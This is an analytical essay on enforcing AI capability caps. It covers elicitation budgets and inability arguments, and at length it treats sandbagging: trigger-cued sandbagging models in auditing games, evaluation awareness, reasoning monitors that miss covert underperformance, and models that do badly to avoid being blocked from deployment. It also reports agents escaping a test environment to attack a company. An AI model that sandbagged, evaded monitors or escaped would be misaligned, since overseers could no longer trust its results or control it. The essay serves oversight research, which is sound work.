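People have known for years that they can get much more out of a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools, and choosing among many answers. They estimated gains similar to the range given earlier, equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, though some were higher.

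Those figures are now mostly of historical interest. They come from other researchers' published results on the models of the time, and inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks it does well on. One formula gave a gain of 1.2 million times in mathematics, and Davidson and colleagues admit that some of its results look implausibly high.

Newer studies vary the inference budget directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger budgets than published tests normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

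| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | A few |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
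| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench comes closest in the table to a measured ceiling, since scores barely moved when the budget rose 600-fold. But allowing repeated answers improved performance by about 14 points, so a tester who accepted only the first answer would have put the ceiling too low. To get the full benefit, a user would need some way of recognising the best answer. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve may reflect a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of long records rather than a limit of the model.

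Models perform much better on cyberattack tasks when they have larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed its simulated attack on a corporate network with less than 30 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that frontier models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. In a separate study of simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

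AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are likely to be the ones a cap is meant to restrict. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a test with a budget that was adequate for last year's model may miss much of what this year's model can do.

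Collecting these statistics is expensive when each trial has a large token budget. Testing one task with one method in 5,800 trials of 50 million tokens each would take 290 billion tokens, or about $2.9 million at Astra's list price for input tokens.

### Estimating what nobody has drawn out

Inspectors can't try every method, so they look for indirect evidence about the ones they haven't tried, for example by fine-tuning the model on the task itself. If the model already has most of the knowledge it needs, a few thousand worked examples may bring the ability out even if nobody has found the right prompt. Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence than failure after prompting alone, but only assuming the training was good enough to bring out whatever ability was there. That assumption is weakest for the most dangerous tasks. Few worked examples of making a pandemic pathogen exist, and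 inspectors should not produce more. They can train and test the model on a harmless substitute, but they must then also assume that the substitute is no harder than the real task.

Another way is to leave a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Applied to a cap, this assumes that later elicitation will improve the model by less than the margin. Suppose a cap forbids models that can complete 40-hour cyber tasks, and the regulator rejects any model that tests at 20 hours or more. A model that tests at 10 hours on a small budget passes. If a larger budget then multiplies its horizon by seven, as AISI found at the frontier, the model can do 70-hour tasks. The margin would have to be at least sevenfold to cover the larger budget alone, and wider to cover better harnesses. A margin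 that wide would forbid many harmless models.

Developers can also have specialists spend weeks getting the best possible performance out of a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to use fine-tuning, tools and teams of cooperating models, with resources matched to those of the attackers it has in mind. This assumes that the specialists will do at least as well as those attackers. The review suggests that the developer also state what resources it expects attackers to have and how much compute it spends on fine-tuning. But five specialists working for four weeks put in only about 800 hours, whereas 10,000 hobbyists who spend an hour each put in 10,000, and the best method any of them finds can spread to everyone.

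The remaining approach is to argue in writing that the model cannot do something, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had found no reliable time horizon for Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. METR had made a similar argument about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered that model a small step from one it had already judged unlikely to pose certain risks, with no risky changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to.

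Arguments of this kind assume that progress is gradual and that the verdict on the previous model was right. But progress can be sudden. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability, and even the lower of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores was about twice the official score of Opus 5. Small gains also add up. METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, about a quarter of its lowest estimate for Sol. A regulator who approved each model because it was only slightly better than the last could eventually approve one that exceeds the limit.

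Other inability arguments rely on the model lacking a skill that the dangerous task requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is a reason to doubt that those models could run an AI research programme alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could greatly speed up a programme in which people supply the judgment. The argument also requires that no method of elicitation would bring out the missing skill, so it needs its own upper bound on that skill.

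Despite these weaknesses, inability arguments can be convincing when a model is far below the limit. It doesn't take thousands of trials to show that a small chess program can't design a virus. If a model fails at even the simplest parts of a task after fine-tuning, and larger budgets make no difference, a regulator can reasonably approve it. Inability is harder to show for models near the limit, because a gain as large as those ARC Prize or AISI measured would put them over it. Developers competing under a cap would build their models as close to it as they could.

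### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's upper limit, testers need tasks that it fails, and they are running short of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. AISI has the same problem with its narrow cyber tasks. Without a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and accepts that the results understate what they can do.

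Testers can write harder tasks, and METR added much longer and more open-ended ones in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week. But METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

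Long tasks are expensive to prepare, because testers have to measure how long people take to do them. If three people each attempt 50 week-long tasks, they need 6,000 hours in total, or about three years of one person's full-time work. Open-ended tasks also need skilled people to mark the answers. By the time the tests are ready, they may be too easy for the next model.

A shortage of hard tasks matters less for a low cap. If a cap forbids breaking into half of a standard set of programs, a model that breaks into all of them violates the cap, and testers don't need to know what else it could do. OpenAI's proposed cap would be somewhere above human level. To show that a model was under it, testers would need tasks that people can't do but whose answers people can check.

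### What outsiders can learn

Most people outside a company can use its model only by sending text and reading the reply. They can find abilities this way but have little basis for ruling any out. If the model refuses a request, they can't tell whether it was unable to help or a safeguard blocked the answer. They can fine-tune the model only if the company allows it, and they can't see whether the training data included the answers to their test.

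METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. The guide matters because an unsuitable harness can hide much of what a model can do. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. It also says that answering some questions, such as whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring, requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

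Outsiders also can't test a model they have never seen. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic covered three internal models that, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, were better than any the public had used. METR also received internal test scores and training information, and interviewed staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The internal models made that argument untenable. An embedded evaluator could find such models, test them before release, and read the developer's records of which harnesses and prompts worked best. The evaluator would start from the best methods the company knew, but would still not know whether better ones existed.

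### What a verified score proves

Outsiders often can't check even the scores that developers publish. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's log-perplexity figures.

Cryptography or secure hardware could in principle solve that problem. The developer would publish a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, which ties the developer to one exact model without revealing it. A tamper-resistant chip could then run the test and sign the result, or the developer could supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly without disclosing the computation's secret contents. Either way, outsiders would know that a particular model, with a particular prompt and harness, had scored X.

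A certificate of a model's score would not show that the model could not score higher. Certificates for Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9% would both have been genuine. Better cryptography can't solve this problem, because a certificate describes a computation that took place, and a capability cap also depends on all the computations that nobody has tried. Proving compliance would take a certificate for every method that people have the resources to try.

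Certificates would be more useful for a capability cap defined by log-perplexity. One certified score could be enough to show whether a base model met the limit, provided that nobody had artificially raised the score.

To enforce a capability cap, a regulator could certify a search instead of a single score. It might publish 2,000 combinations of prompt, harness and fine-tuning recipe, and forbid any model that scores above 50 with any of them. Secure hardware could confirm that the developer had tried all 2,000 and that the best score was 48. Inspectors could then prove that a model complied with the rule as firmly as they could prove that it broke the rule. But an attacker could use a method that was not on the list, so the regulator would have to add new methods as people discovered them and retest approved models.

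## Whether models hold back in tests

Inspectors usually assume in their calculations that a model does its best, but it may be *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. A sandbagging model may score badly even when testers have found a good method, whereas in ordinary under-elicitation they haven't found one.

Sandbagging also differs from refusing to answer, because testers can see refusals and adjust for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 questions about the practical difficulties of making biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. Testers can't make that adjustment for wrong answers, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model knew the right one.

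### Trained, told or unprompted

The usual definition of sandbagging comes from van der Weij and co-authors (2024). They showed that leading models could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026).

A model may sandbag because somebody trained it to, because somebody told it to, or without anyone asking. Researchers have often trained or told models to sandbag so that they have known cases to study. A developer that wanted to understate its model's abilities could do the same. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, if it tried to erase a dangerous ability and only hid it.

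There is less evidence of unprompted sandbagging. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Meinke and co-authors in which models deliberately underperformed without explicit instructions to do so. This happened in controlled settings, not in ordinary use.

### A blind search for sandbagging

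*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could identify models trained to sandbag. The researchers, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams of three or four people. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science, hacking puzzles, and noughts and crosses.

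The red team trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless their input contained a secret cue. With the cue, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, to show that it still had the ability. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave some of them harmless quirks to make them look suspicious.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train them on up to 16 correct demonstrations. The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

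| Model | What it really did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling them all honest without testing them. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

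Reading the models' answers and trying different prompts misled the blue team most. These methods missed Cedar and made honest models look as if they were sandbagging, though a better prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points. The team also used *probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests but also raised false alarms, and the team did not rely on them.

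Training worked best, as a single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking puzzles or on Yew. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, bringing the total to four correct verdicts out of five. Baobab, an honest model, would still have been difficult to judge because a demonstration also improved its science score.

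Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples of the test itself to remove any sandbagging. They also call for more research into whether this will keep working and how to detect sandbagging better. Their experiment had one blue team and only ten models, including five simpler ones from a trial game, which is too few to give reliable detection rates. It also represents a malicious developer better than a model that sandbags unprompted. A model that had to reason about whether to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the testers' methods and be harder to catch.

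### Scores below chance

Psychologists have a different way to catch people who exaggerate an impairment. On a test of 100 questions with two options each, a person who guesses will get about 50 right and has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting 30 or fewer. Somebody who scores 30 almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for the same pattern in three small language models. Cacioli told the models to underperform on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Guessing would give a score of 10%. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so none was below chance.

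Cacioli told three models to do badly on multiple-choice questions. Two of them, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, got worse, but by favouring options in the middle of the list instead of avoiding correct answers. On physics questions where the correct answer was option E, its score rose by 33 percentage points.

He also tried telling the models to choose the least likely answer. Qwen and Phi then scored below 10% in seven of eight cases, and as low as 2.4%. They could avoid correct answers, but did not do so when told to underperform.

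In a follow-up, Cacioli reordered the answer options to check whether Llama was responding to their content. Llama chose E about half the time in either order. But it chose the same letter for a given question in both orders only 37% of the time, below the 50% he had set in advance as proof that it was choosing by position. He suggests that testers look for an unusual spread of answers, but he has shown this pattern in only one small model and does not know how often the check would wrongly flag a model that was not holding back.

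A score below chance would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a model can stay under a cap without scoring that low. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would be well above chance even if every question had only two options. Under a cap of 75%, Astra would have passed, and a check for below-chance scores would not have detected the underperformance.

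### Recovering the ability

Inspectors with full access to a model can also try to restore its performance by changing its internal workings. Niyigaba and colleagues did this with *attention heads*, components that move information between different parts of a text. They gave four models, with 20 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same 400 questions and told them to answer either correctly or incorrectly. They then sorted the heads into groups that tended to be active together. When the models underperformed, the connections within these groups weakened in all four models, whichever of four grouping methods the researchers used.

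The researchers then switched off the small share of heads that had lost the most connections. In every combination of model and grouping method, this recovered more of the withheld performance, on average, than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. When the models were answering honestly, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

Niyigaba and colleagues had to compare each model when it was honest with the same model when it was sandbagging to choose the heads. An inspector with a suspect model would not know which of its answers were honest. The inspector could tell the model to underperform and look for the heads involved, but would then have to assume that unprompted sandbagging uses the same heads.

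Fine-tuning requires no such comparison. It usually works because a sandbagging model already has the ability, so training only has to stop the model from withholding it. But fine-tuning may also improve an honest model, so when a model improves, testers can't tell whether they have uncovered an ability or taught one.

Whether a model was holding back matters much less under a cap, because the definition of capability given earlier counts everything the model can do after fine-tuning within the budget. A model that exceeds the limit in a single demonstration has broken the cap, whether or not it was sandbagging. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove that a model was holding back, as long as they can get it to stop.

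Fine-tuning might fail to restore a model's full performance. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations from other tests did not restore it, so inspectors need correct examples of the task they are testing, and these are scarce for the most dangerous tasks. Inspectors could instead reward the model whenever it succeeds, but this does not work if the model never succeeds. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of their own goals.

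If inspectors can't confidently restore a model's performance, they have to rely on detecting sandbagging, and false alarms become a serious problem. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 sandbag, and that a detector catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Only nine of the 108 models it flags are sandbagging. Just one sandbagging model is left among the 892 it doesn't flag, but that result depends on the detector's 90% success rate. Researchers can measure such a rate only on known cases, and nearly all of those are models that somebody trained or told to sandbag. Nobody knows whether the rate would be the same for models that sandbag unprompted.

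### Models that recognise a test

A model can't hold back only during tests unless it can recognise them, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. The figure was 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The true rates could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without writing so.

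Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, which goes further than the conclusion in the system card. In AISI's tests, too, Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

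OpenAI found less awareness in simulations of its employees' coding work. Astra showed signs of it in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed awareness. Awareness visible in the written reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour in these simulations.

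These results concern how a model behaves, not how capable it is. Many capability tests are easy to recognize as tests, and an exam on virology, for example, is hard to disguise. This matters if recognizing the test would lead the model to do worse. A high score still proves an ability, since a model can't fake solving a hard problem. But a low score supports the conclusion that a model is below the limit only if inspectors have separate evidence that it was trying.

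The model's written reasoning used to be a good source of that evidence. In the WMDP experiment, OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning and look for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI told the models to hide what they were doing, this monitor still caught nearly 100% of the questions Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored but didn't tell it to hide anything, the monitor did about as well as before.

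Newer models may make this worse. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model held back on biology tests, because OpenAI measured little progress while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. His explanation is possible but unconfirmed. Different tests often give different results, and two experts who examined the model found it weak at devising biological threats.

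### A reason to look weak

A cap gives a capable model a stronger reason to sandbag than a trigger does, because a high score can rule out its release altogether. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly after the models worked out that a high score would prevent their deployment. The article does not name the experiments, but its account fits the study by Meinke and co-authors. This is some evidence that models sandbag for this kind of reason, at least when an experiment presents it to them.

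None of these sources documents a confirmed case of a model sandbagging unprompted in a real pre-release test. AISI looked for a related behaviour, unprompted sabotage of AI safety research, and found none in Astra. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. These results are mildly reassuring, but a model that recognised the tests could also have produced them.

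A cap could also lead to sandbagging in models that have no goals of their own. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all of which could exceed the limit, but one happens to do badly on the tests. The developer has to discard or retrain the 19 that score above the limit, and sells the other. If this happened with every new model, developers would keep selecting for low test scores, even unintentionally.

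Inspectors could test whether a model holds back in order to be released by giving it the same questions twice, once with a statement that high scores will prevent its release and once with a statement that they will allow it. A lower score under the first statement would be direct evidence of sandbagging. Equal scores would be less conclusive, because a model that had read about the cap during training might ignore both statements and hold back both times.

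## Whether developers would understate capability near a limit

Developers do most of the testing of their own models, so they can get a low score by testing half-heartedly or reporting selectively, even if the model itself is not sandbagging. How tempted they are depends on what they gain by staying below the limit and what they risk by understating capability.

### When understating pays

Let *G* be the developer's gain from reporting a result below the line, *q* the chance that a regulator catches it, and *F* the fine. Understating pays when

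*G* > *q* × *F*

A hypothetical company with a turnover of $40 billion faces a fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, if it is caught understating its model's capability. Reporting honestly that the model is over the limit would delay the launch and cost the company $500 million. If the regulator has a 25% chance of catching an understatement, the expected fine is $300 million, so understating leaves the company $200 million better off on average.

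| Change to the example | Gain from understating | Expected fine | Does understating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Chance of detection rises to 50% | $500 million | $600 million | No |
| Fine rises to 6% of turnover | $500 million | $600 million | No |
| Faster review halves the cost of delay | $250 million | $300 million | No |
| A cap forbids the model, which is worth $5 billion | $5 billion | $300 million | Yes |

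A developer would break even on understating capability if the chance of detection were 42%, the fine were 5% of turnover, or the delay cost $300 million. Regulators can therefore encourage honesty by working faster as well as by imposing larger penalties.

The last row shows why a cap creates more temptation than a trigger. Even if the regulator were certain to catch the company, a fine of $1.2 billion would not outweigh a gain of $5 billion. It would help to take the model off the market as well. If detection comes early enough to wipe out the whole gain, the company keeps *G* only when nobody catches it, and understating pays when

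(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *F*

In the original example, a 30% chance of detection would then be enough to make honest reporting more profitable than understating capability, compared with about 81% under the cap. But if a regulator discovers the understatement after a year of sales, withdrawing the model takes back little of the developer's gain unless the regulator can also confiscate the profits.

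The chance of detection, *q*, depends on somebody discovering what the model can do and the regulator then proving that the company broke the rule. If each step has a 50% chance, *q* is 25%. Falsifying a result leaves evidence of wrongdoing, but if a company only makes convenient choices, the chance of proof might fall to 10%, which would reduce *q* to 5% and the expected fine to $60 million.

### Lower results without a lie

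OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how many choices go into a single rating. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as "High" or, above that, "Critical". For a "High" rating in cybersecurity, a model had to reach set scores on three tests: professional hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. Reaching all three scores still did not guarantee the rating. A developer that wanted fewer "High" ratings could add a fourth test, because a model that narrowly fails any one test is not rated "High".

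The web test, CVE-Bench, has 40 tasks, but OpenAI ran only 34 because of technical problems. A developer could cite such problems to drop the tasks its model was best at. In this case the omission could hardly have hidden any capability, because GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the 34 tasks and would have scored between 76.5% and 91.5% on all 40.

The scoring rule can matter more than the tasks. OpenAI gave the model credit for a hacking puzzle if it succeeded within 12 attempts, but scored the web test on single attempts to measure consistency. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts would score 10% under the single-attempt rule and 72% under the 12-attempt rule. A company could also report a much lower score for the same model by counting refusals as failures, whereas OpenAI counts them as successes.

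A developer can also understate a model's capability by putting less effort into elicitation. It might assign two engineers for a week instead of ten for two months, then truthfully report that it tested the model in its standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, and an inspector could not call the lower score false.

A company could also understate a model's capability through the timing of its tests. It could test the model in March, continue post-training until June, and release it with the March results. It could also wait until after approval to finish a better harness. Requiring new tests after every change would prevent this, but it would be expensive for companies that update their models every few weeks.

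Compute limits leave room for discretion over what counts as one training run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵, and sells the result as a second model. If the regulator counts each stage separately, both models are legal, although the second took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The European Commission's guidelines would count both stages towards the second model's total. But they exclude exploratory experiments, so a developer could still call a run exploratory and later reuse what it produced.

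### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An ambiguous threshold lets a developer choose the reading that suits it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the meaning of a disputed phrase in a company's policy can become a legal question.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53 with this release. OpenAI had rated the model "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place.

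OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

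OpenAI could not be sure that the model had reached the "High" level in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model had. It could not measure autonomy definitively either, but it concluded that the model was below the autonomy threshold. That conclusion may well have been right, but a regulator enforcing a cap would want the cautious assumption in both cases.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after a separate incident in July in which AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke California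 law.

The Midas Project made further allegations in September. In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign each model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-6 Astra or for two GPT-5.6 releases. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law, and it had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control. If the allegation is correct, the public got no rating for that danger, and a missing rating is harder to challenge than one that looks too low.

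### A threshold crossed in July?

The Hugging Face attack raised a more serious question about OpenAI's ratings. Its Preparedness Framework reserves the "Critical" rating for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston argued that the July attack appeared to meet this definition. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for dispute, because it requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the agents had shown the most severe kind, such as taking control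 of a computer's operating system.

One of the two models involved in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High". Fortune (2026) reports that the other was an unreleased model that OpenAI never named and has since deactivated. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated "Critical", so it had not given the unnamed model that rating. OpenAI may not have understated the model's ability, since the attack may have fallen short of the definition of "Critical". But a developer can avoid an awkward public rating by keeping a model internal, so a cap would need to cover internal models too.

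### Changing the rule instead of the result

A company that wrote its own limit can change it, which is easier than understating a result. Anthropic had pledged to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

Anthropic's change shows that competition can make a company give up a limit it had accepted voluntarily. Anthropic made the change openly, so it is not evidence of dishonest testing. Companies can't rewrite a legal cap, so the same pressure would push them to influence the tests and the interpretation of the rule instead.

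Under a compute limit, widespread avoidance could show up as *bunching*, an unusual number of models just below the limit. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes just below a tax threshold. If developers reported 15 models between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and only two in the next band of the same width, a regulator would have reason to investigate. But some of those developers might have trained smaller models to comply with the limit, which is its purpose. Public estimates are also too rough for this test, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and outsiders can't tell whether a model used 9 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

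### Evidence that developers will admit to strength

The "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex is good evidence that developers don't routinely understate capability. OpenAI applied it as a precaution and accepted a commercial cost. According to Fortune (2026), the company held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and limited the riskiest security uses to vetted professionals.

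OpenAI also moved quickly with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" abilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. After more tests, OpenAI gave Astra that rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes one drawback of the stronger safeguards, which could mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

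Despite the "Critical" rating, OpenAI released Astra two days later with additional protections. This shows that a developer may declare a dangerous ability when doing so leads to safeguards. It is weaker evidence of what the same developer would do if the declaration meant it could never sell the model.

Companies also want customers to know how strong their models are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra opens by calling it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and gives the "Critical" rating in the next sentence. The rating warns the public, but buyers also learn from it that the model is unusually good at security work. A developer that understated its model's capability to stay under a cap would have to convince inspectors that the model was weak while still persuading customers that it was powerful. Inspectors could compare the two accounts, and customers would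 soon notice if the model did better work than the developer had reported.

That protection works best for general ability. A company can advertise a model's programming ability and say nothing about its skill at cyberattacks. If safeguards block dangerous requests, ordinary customers won't discover that skill either.

A leading developer may gain by emphasising danger. In August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although Fortune (2026) reports that it had lobbied against the law the year before. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* is more cautious about calling this a reversal, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor criticised fragmented state rules without naming SB 53. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a company that expects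 rules to hurt its rivals more than itself has less reason to make its models look weak.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product built to pass an official test. The company sold about 11 million of them with software that could recognise an emissions test, which in the American cars used signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

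Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, and were not looking for fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then admitted the truth in September 2015 after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models. That the company gave in to the threat of losing market access after resisting questions fits the earlier calculation about withdrawing a model.

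The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. Managers who weighed that sum against any realistic chance of detection should have stopped. They may have badly underestimated the chance, or cared more about their own targets than about the company's eventual losses. The inequality assumes that a company weighs its interests as a whole, so a penalty that should deter the company may not deter the people who run the tests.

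An AI developer could copy Volkswagen's method by training a model to do badly whenever it recognises a test. Inspectors would find this harder to expose than the emissions software. Researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's help, and driving them was enough to produce the hidden emissions. Outsiders can't obtain an internal AI model, and ordinary use of a released one may never involve the forbidden ability. Testers would have to know what to ask for and get past the safeguards.

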